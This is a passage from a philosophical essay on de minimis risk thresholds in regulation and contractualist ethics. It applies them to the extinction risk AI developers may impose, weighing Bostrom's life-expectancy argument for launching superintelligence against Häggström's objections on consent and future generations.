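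The EPA's decision on phosphorus plants is harder to reconcile with contractualism. It left some neighbours with a risk of about 1 in 1,000, partly because so few deaths were likely. A contractualist would have compared the most exposed neighbour's complaint with the largest burden that controls would have put on any one person, regardless of the number of victims.

Finkel's (2016) slides for a talk, *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints*, give a more extreme example. He says regulators generally treat 200,000 people at a risk of 1 in 100,000 as a graver problem than 199 people at a risk of 1 in 100, though the expected deaths are 2 and 1.99. Each of the 199 has a complaint a thousand times as strong as that of anyone in the larger group, so any contractualist who compares individuals would help the 199 first. Finkel cites no cases, but officials reasoned the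 same way in the phosphorus decision.

He also points out that regulators treat small risks and small costs differently. They sometimes round risks below one in a million down to zero. If a life is worth $6 million, avoiding a one-in-a-million risk is worth $6 to each person. But regulators count a cost of $6 to each of 300 million Americans in full, as $1.8 billion. This follows neither contractualism nor utilitarianism, since contractualists would refuse to add up either the risks or the costs, and utilitarians would add up both.

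**Benefits.** On the ex ante view, the risk people must accept depends on what they and others would lose without the risky activity. Some regulation follows this pattern. The UK tolerates ten times as much risk for workers, who get paid, as for the public. But the FDA can't weigh a food additive's benefits, so its threshold is the same for a useful preservative as for a pointless dye. On the ex ante view, people should also accept Frick's second vaccine, even though it carries as much risk of death as ten years at the UK's upper limit for the public.

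An example from Adler shows how much benefits can matter when the risk to each person stays the same. It uses a rights-based theory that permits a deadly risk only if the benefits are worth many times the expected deaths. Suppose a dirty industrial process saves $70 million a year and causes ten extra deaths, valued at $6 million each, or $60 million in total. The highest individual risk is 1 in 10,000.

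| Process | Savings a year | Expected deaths a year | Savings divided by value of deaths | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $70 million | 10 | 1.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safer | $70 million | 0.1 | 117 | 1 in a million |
| Safer but less useful | $0.7 million | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 in a million |

If the theory requires a ratio of at least ten, for example, only the process in the middle row passes. The process in the last row carries the same individual risk, and a de minimis threshold of one in a million would allow both. A contractualist wouldn't add up the savings in this way, but also has no reason to treat the two processes alike.

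Contractualists focus on the person with the strongest complaint, who for most hazards is the most exposed person. The EPA's air pollution rules fit this approach, but the FDA uses the 90th-percentile consumer, which leaves out the most exposed tenth, or about 20 million people in a population of 200 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the average person living near a plant.

The FDA used one in a million as a practical substitute for zero, and Kelly searched for a moral reason for the figure and found none. The reasons given in the documents behind the nuclear and British limits come closer to what a contractualist would want. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first goal is to protect individuals, and the Commission defended its figure by asking whether people near a plant would have any special concern about the risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* says that one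 kind of safety criterion starts from the premise that all individuals have unconditional rights to certain levels of protection.

HSE's premise is the closest thing in these documents to a reason owed to each person, but it mainly supports the upper limit. It does little to justify giving less attention to a risk below one in a million a year. An unconditional right also differs from a contractualist complaint, which always depends on how the alternatives would affect other people.

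### Adler's case against cut-offs

Regulators might be following a contractualist principle badly, in which case the threshold would still have some moral authority. Adler doubts that any moral theory could give it that authority. He goes through the main families of theory to argue that fully rational officials who wanted to do the right thing would never use a threshold.

For theories that judge policies by their effects on well-being, he uses a formula. Take any outcome, such as a flood, and let *p* be its probability under a policy. Then:

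value of the policy = *p* × (expected well-being if it happens) + (1 − *p*) × (expected well-being if it doesn't)

The outcome matters less in proportion as *p* falls, but it never drops out of the calculation. Replacing a small *p* with zero may usually give nearly the right answer, but a fully rational official could calculate the exact answer without effort and would have no reason to approximate.

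Theories of rights look more promising, because it seems plausible that you wrong somebody only if the risk you impose is large enough. In Adler's counterexample, someone plays Russian roulette on you for thrills, with a bomb that has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding, and it explodes. Most people would say that the player has wronged you, though the risk was a tenth of the usual threshold. You could exempt only risks that nobody imposes on purpose, since those often have benefits. But then the benefits justify the exemption, and a theory can take account of benefits directly. Adler also notes that a threshold wouldn't prevent a ban on ordinary activities such as driving to work, which carries more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

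Adler's treatment of social-contract theories is less complete. Self-interested people who maximise their expected well-being would have no use for a cut-off, for the reason shown in the formula. Neither would people who follow John Rawls's cautious rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad, since they consider every possible result, however unlikely. Adler does not settle whether Scanlon's kind of theory would support a cut-off. He doubts that concern for other people would introduce one, but allows that it might appear if the parties were choosing general rules for officials with limited time and ability.

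That exception may be broad enough to justify a contractualist threshold. Scanlon's test explicitly concerns principles for the general regulation of behaviour, which people must apply with limited cognitive abilities. A contractualist could therefore agree with everything Adler says about ideal officials and still defend a threshold for real ones.

Adler thinks the only plausible defence of cut-offs is officials' limited ability to analyse risks. Suppose a full analysis of a chemical costs $1 million, a quick estimate of individual risk costs $10,000, and nine chemicals in ten fall below the threshold. Analysing 1,000 chemicals in full would cost $1 billion. Screening them first and fully analysing only the 100 above the threshold would cost $110 million. But officials also need to know how many deaths they would fail to prevent by not analysing the other 900, and finding out exactly would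 mean doing the analyses they wanted to avoid. Adler concludes that some cut-offs are probably justified, but that nobody has a good method for telling which.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson go further in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), arguing that a cut-off either tells people to ignore risks they shouldn't ignore, such as a certain death, or is something that people with ordinary abilities and limited information can't use. In the roulette wheel case, each of the 40 million Californians has a chance of being the one who dies that is far below any threshold, so an official who ignored each of those possibilities in turn would ignore a death that is sure to happen. The official can avoid this by asking about the chance that anyone dies, but must then group all the small possibilities correctly, and the cut-off no longer saves much work. If they are right, the defence that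 Adler leaves open for real officials is weaker than it looks.

Adler also objects to judging hazards by individual risk. In 2005 he argued that regulators should use population risk, or another measure that rises with the number of people exposed, and that their reliance on individual risk is hard to defend on contractualist grounds too. His 2025 book, *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, replaces the count of deaths with a measure of how each policy affects people's well-being over their whole lives. Under this measure, the value of reducing someone's risk depends on their age, health and income. In one version of the theory, it is also greater for people whose lives are going badly. The new measure still has no level below which a risk stops counting.

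### Other explanations of the practice

Administrative convenience explains much of how regulators use risk thresholds. Under the 1990 air pollution law and at abandoned waste sites, the EPA uses a risk of one in a million to decide whether to look further, which is how a screening device should work. But convenience doesn't explain why a food additive above the threshold is rejected outright.

The FDA needed a numerical threshold because chemists can't prove that meat contains no trace of a drug. Some writers have argued more generally that a risk is too small to regulate if nobody could ever show that it had killed anyone. Adler rejects this argument. Proving the cause of a death matters in court afterwards, but regulators act beforehand, and they already prohibit some risks whose victims nobody could identify. Large risks can also be hard to trace. If two polluters each add a 1-in-10 chance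 of cancer, a patient may never know which was responsible.

Cost-benefit reasoning can produce what looks like a threshold without using one. If removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth $6 a person, removing it for 1,000 people is worth $6,000, which is less than almost any regulation costs. For 300 million people it is worth $1.8 billion, which could pay for a good deal of regulation. An agency that compared costs and benefits would therefore ignore small risks to small groups and become stricter as the group grew. Travis and colleagues found that pattern, and the ex ante view doesn't predict it.

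Statute accounts for some of the differences between agencies, but it does not explain well why the figure is one in a million. Congress wrote that figure into the Clean Air Act only after the FDA had spent more than a decade making it familiar.

These explanations account less well for the EPA's focus on a hypothetical person at a factory fence. A cost-benefit analysis would value eliminating that person's one-in-a-million risk at $6, and a screening test could just as easily use the average resident. Asking what happens to the most exposed person resembles asking who has the strongest complaint. But a belief in equal rights to protection, like the one HSE starts from, would also lead a regulator to ask about the most exposed person. And the risk to that person didn't always determine what the EPA decided, as its decisions on benzene leaks and phosphorus plants show.

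## Judging what follows when a risk exceeds the threshold

A risk above a de minimis threshold needs a justification, and regulators often accept one, as OSHA's benzene standard and the middle region of the UK scheme show. Hubinger's estimate is 100,000 times the US cancer threshold, so developers owe the people at risk a justification, but the ratio doesn't show that AI development is wrong. Häggström thinks developers should have to give their justification before they release a system.

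### Bostrom's argument from life expectancy

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) makes the most developed case for taking a large risk, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, where the operation may kill the patient but the disease will soon do so if left untreated. He argues that everyone alive is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

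Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. His simplest calculation goes like this:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. That is roughly the gap between global life expectancy, 73, and the median age, a little over 30.
2. If the launch succeeds, medicine stops ageing and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
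3. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Call the probability of this *x*.
4. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true if *x* is below 97.1%.

The limit depends heavily on the second step. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the average person would have 60 years left after a successful launch, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Bostrom also allows for better lives after the launch. If a year then were worth two years now, both limits would rise, to 98.6% and 66.7%.

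By this standard, Hubinger's 10% risk is easy to justify. A 90% chance of 60 years is worth 54 expected years, compared with 40 without the launch. Any gain of more than about four and a half years would be enough. So a risk far above every regulatory limit can still be a good bet for the average person, if the gain is real and the only alternative is never to build the system.

### The young and the old

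The same formula gives different limits to people with different remaining life expectancies. For example, a 20-year-old might expect 60 more years and an 80-year-old ten.

| | 20-year-old | Average person | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Highest risk worth taking, if success gives 1,400 years | 95.7% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Highest risk worth taking, if success adds 20 years | 25% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
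| Change in expected years at a 30% risk, if success adds 20 years | −4 | +2 | +11 |

At a 30% risk, the average person gains two expected years from launching, but the 20-year-old loses four. A contractualist wouldn't decide by the average alone, because the 20-year-old has the strongest complaint against launching.

The 80-year-old also has a complaint against not launching, because they would lose 11 expected years, more than the 20-year-old would lose from a launch. If complaints were measured only by expected years lost, the 80-year-old's would be stronger until the risk reached about 36%. But this measure treats dying of old age and dying because of a company's decision as the same kind of loss, which many moral philosophers would dispute.

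Bostrom agrees that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that the case for speed is stronger if benefits to the worst off count for more. One objection is that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, so extra years matter much less to them than to a young person. Bostrom replies that old age looks unattractive now because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

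### Waiting for a safer launch

Developers can also delay a launch while researchers make the system safer. With each year of delay, some people lose their chance of a longer life, but the risk that the launch kills everyone falls.

In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by five percentage points and costs each person a 2.5% chance of dying first, so it is worth waiting. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year removes only one point and no longer repays the wait. The formula for the best launch date in his appendix implies that developers should launch when the risk falls to

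(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400). The speed of safety research is r, which equals −ln(1 − g) if research removes a share g of the remaining risk each year. If g is 10%, r is about 0.105 and the launch risk is 19%.

The first three columns of delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last two columns apply the formula above.

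| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Launch when risk falls to | Same, using the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The last column corrects what seems to be an overestimate of the deaths that occur during a delay. A 1-in-40 yearly risk would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the actual total is 62 million. Most people die late in life, so a population with an average of 40 years left doesn't lose a fortieth of its members each year. For short delays, the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year is the better figure. If the risk starts at Hubinger's 10% and research removes a tenth of it each year,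 launching immediately is best under Bostrom's figures, but waiting about four and a half years is best under the actual death rate.

The 20-year-old has even more reason to wait. Bostrom assumes that after a launch everyone would have the mortality risk of a healthy 20-year-old, so an immediate launch would not lower the 20-year-old's own risk. Their chance of dying from ordinary causes over the next ten years is roughly 1%, so they would benefit from a ten-year delay if it reduced a 10% launch risk to less than about 9%. If the 80-year-old's yearly risk stayed constant, they would have a 63% chance of dying during the delay, and would do better with an immediate launch at any launch risk below about 63%.

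The answers also change if people care less about distant years than about the next few. If research makes no progress and the launch risk stays at 50%, Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately, but discounting future years by 3% a year makes it favour never launching.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. He worries that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. A pause might also never end, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting another few decades will always suit them.

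The 97% figure is a weaker defence when delay is possible. A patient who would accept a 97% risk from surgery if there were no alternative would still refuse it if a much safer operation were available next year. The UK duty to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable rests on the same idea. To meet it, a developer would have to show why the drawbacks of further delay outweighed the benefits.

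### What a gain in life expectancy leaves out

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explained that the simple calculation only shows the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling that risk acceptable would be misleading. His table's heading, "Acceptable AI-risk", probably encouraged the misreading.

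A harder problem comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that *x* could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader objected online that the formula would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. If a fair lottery picked the survivors, each person's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies. An ex ante contractualist who measured complaints only by life expectancy would have to permit both.

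Bostrom replied that setting up a lottery to kill people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the results are equally good. He also pointed out that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to justify killing people. Someone who defends a launch then has to explain why it is more like letting technology progress than like setting up the lottery.

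In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people don't value their lives the way the model assumes. He thinks the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would take for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a plausible guess, but he cites no survey. If Bostrom's supporters answer that people are confused about what they want, he says, they are proposing to overrule everyone for their own good.

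Bostrom allows for some caution by giving later years of life less weight than earlier ones. He notes that few people would take a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. An adjustment of 0 means that every year counts equally, and 1 means that each doubling of a life adds the same value. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Applied directly to the two life expectancies, it lowers the limits only slightly, from 97% to about 93% and from 33% to about 26%. To represent Häggström's average person, who would refuse a 20% risk of death for a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the model would need a much higher figure of about 0.94.

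Häggström also cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little, so counting them strengthens the case for waiting. Bostrom accepts that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible theory. He left an analysis that includes future people for later work, and Häggström thinks he published the wrong analysis first.

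### Aaronson's 2% and a limit for each release

Some people have named the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Aaronson says he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". He calls this number his "Faust parameter", after the legendary scholar who sold his soul for knowledge.

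Readers confused this limit with his estimate of the actual risk, which happens to be similar. He puts the chance that the race to build AI will play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it will play such a role in saving humanity at about the same or higher. On balance he favours continuing AI research with extreme caution. Even a slightly higher estimate of the extinction risk would exceed his limit.

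A 2% chance of extinction is 20,000 times the US cancer threshold and amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Aaronson is describing the risk he would accept, and his reason may not persuade others. Someone who doesn't much care about humanity's greatest questions would face the same 2% for a smaller benefit, so a contractualist would ask how Aaronson could justify the risk to that person.

Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If one company may release a model with a 2% chance of killing everyone, its next model and its competitors' models presumably get the same allowance. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each one could carry at most about a 1 in 1,700 risk. With a limit of one in a million per release, the total would reach 2% after about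 20,000 releases.

This calculation treats the risk from each release as independent. If the danger depends mostly on one unknown fact, such as whether superintelligent systems can be controlled, the risks overlap and the total grows more slowly. Several harmless releases would still offer little reassurance about later ones, because the later models would be more capable. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting one limit on total risk for all developers to share.

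### Consent from everyone at risk

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation. Doctors need each patient's informed consent, which means the patient understands the risks and agrees to them. An AI launch would impose its risks on 8 billion people, including some who want the launch now, some who would rather wait and many who have never heard of it.

Häggström explains why medical consent doesn't transfer to large engineering projects. If any affected person could veto a project, much of the technological progress that made people richer would never have happened. But without a veto, people who refuse still bear the risk. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks it inappropriate to call this informed consent because individuals can't opt out. The closest parallel to superintelligence in this literature may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration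 of the climate, because it too could affect almost everyone on Earth.

Häggström concludes that AI developers need a different kind of permission, which he calls democratically legitimate collective consent. This would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and an electorate that understood the subject, and he thinks neither condition is met now. He adds that even a successful launch would disrupt jobs and transform society, so developers would need permission for that as well.

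An election in one country can't authorise a risk to people in others. In his more recent essay, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent and asks for it from a solid majority of the world's population. He admits that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a ban, which he says might be a bit much. No existing institution could hold such a global vote, so for now his standard would also rule out a launch.

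Majority consent has a further weakness for a contractualist, who judges a decision by the strongest individual complaint against it rather than by how many people favor it. In the version of Bostrom's model where success adds 20 years of life and the risk of extinction is 30%, people with less than about 47 years left would gain expected years, and those with more would lose them. The losers would be people under about 30, who make up close to half of humanity, including all the children, who cannot vote. Older voters could approve the launch by a large majority without giving the young any reason to accept it.

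Consent still matters on the contractualist view. People have good reason to want a say in risks to their own lives, and a principle that let a few companies decide for everyone would be easier to reject than one that required a vote. But Scanlon's test depends on what people could reasonably reject, which may differ from how they would vote, since a majority can approve something unfair and a voter can oppose something that harms nobody.

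### Refusing a risk and asking for help with it

A person who objects to a risk from AI may be demanding that developers stop imposing it, or that someone else, such as a charity or a government, spend money on reducing it. Some contractualists have argued that the second demand is weak.

Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, considers whether donors should fund work against extinction or give to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes bed nets. The paper applies the ex ante view to claims for help. In its example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and you can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would prevent two expected deaths and helping Amy only half of one, but Amy's claim is 50 times as strong as any other person's, so on this view you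 should probably help her.

Fischer and his co-author then apply this to extinction. Researchers commonly assume that work against extinction might lower its probability by 1 in 10,000. This would save 800,000 lives in expectation but improve each person's chance of survival by only 1 in 10,000. Fischer and his co-author conclude that a donor should usually help people in extreme poverty, who each stand to gain much more.

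A risk of 1 in 10,000 is 100 times the US lifetime cancer threshold, so by regulators' standards it isn't negligible. The claim is outweighed only because the donor could help someone who needs the money more. Fischer and his co-author also conceded that if the chance of extinction from AI is high enough, and a project can reduce it by enough, then work on AI should clearly take priority even on the contractualist view. They doubted that most people would think so, partly because many estimates of AI risk were quite low.

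In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran draws a more sceptical conclusion. She argues against *longtermism*, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. In her main example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% chance of getting a fatal disease. A cheap pill would remove the risk, but the same resources could almost certainly cure Arthur, who already has the disease. Giving everybody the pill would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but on the ex ante view, Arthur's claim is still far stronger than anyone else's.

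An ex post contractualist might choose the pill, because about 5,000 people would die without it. Curran replies that this reasoning holds only if the risks are independent. In a second version of the case, either all 100 million people get the disease or none do, as with a supervolcano or a hostile AI. The ex post view then discounts each complaint as steeply as the ex ante view does, as it did with Steuwer's gas, so both views favor Arthur.

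This argument seems to have implausible implications. Curran tests it with a city of 10 million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. The government can either build protection for the city or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Most people think it should protect the city, but the argument implies that it should save Donald.

She offers two partial solutions. A government that runs many such projects can be fairly confident that together they will save lives, even if it expects each one to make no difference. Also, the longer the protection lasts, the more likely the volcano is to erupt while it is in place. Neither solution fully satisfies her. On the strict contractualist view, the claims for a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives are still weaker than the claim of someone who would certainly die, even though the programme sounds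 worthwhile. A useless project could also gain approval by joining a successful programme.

Curran thinks these replies do little for projects aimed at the far future, because we have so little influence over it. That reason is much weaker for a danger in the next decade. If the risk from AI is 10% and a law would halve it, each person's chance of survival would rise by five percentage points, 1,000 times the improvement from Curran's pill.

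The complaint against developers depends on the total risk they impose, not on how much any single project would reduce it. In Häggström's taxi example, a passenger's complaint against a driver who wants to jump the bridge reflects the full 1% risk. The same passenger would have only a weak claim on a stranger to pay for better warning lights that cut the risk by 1 in 10,000. If AI developers together impose a 10% risk, each person's complaint against them as a group is 1,000 times as strong as their claim on a donor to fund a project that cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000. Fischer's and Curran's arguments concern how donors and governments should spend limited money, and they don't justify developers imposing the risk.

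But comparing individuals can also support the developers' case for launching. Suppose a patient will certainly die within a year without superintelligence, and a launch would cure them unless it killed everyone. At a 10% risk, launching raises the patient's chance of surviving by 90 percentage points and lowers a healthy 20-year-old's by about 10. Under the method that favours Amy and Arthur, the patient has the stronger claim.

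One reply is that cures take time to test and distribute, so the patient's chance of benefiting may be small. Another is that the launch would impose a risk on the 20-year-old, whereas a delay would only withhold help from the patient. Fischer and his co-author find it harder to justify helping one person by harming others than by leaving others without help. Contractualists disagree about how much harder it is, and someone who gives the difference little weight could accept a risk of 10% or more to help the dying.
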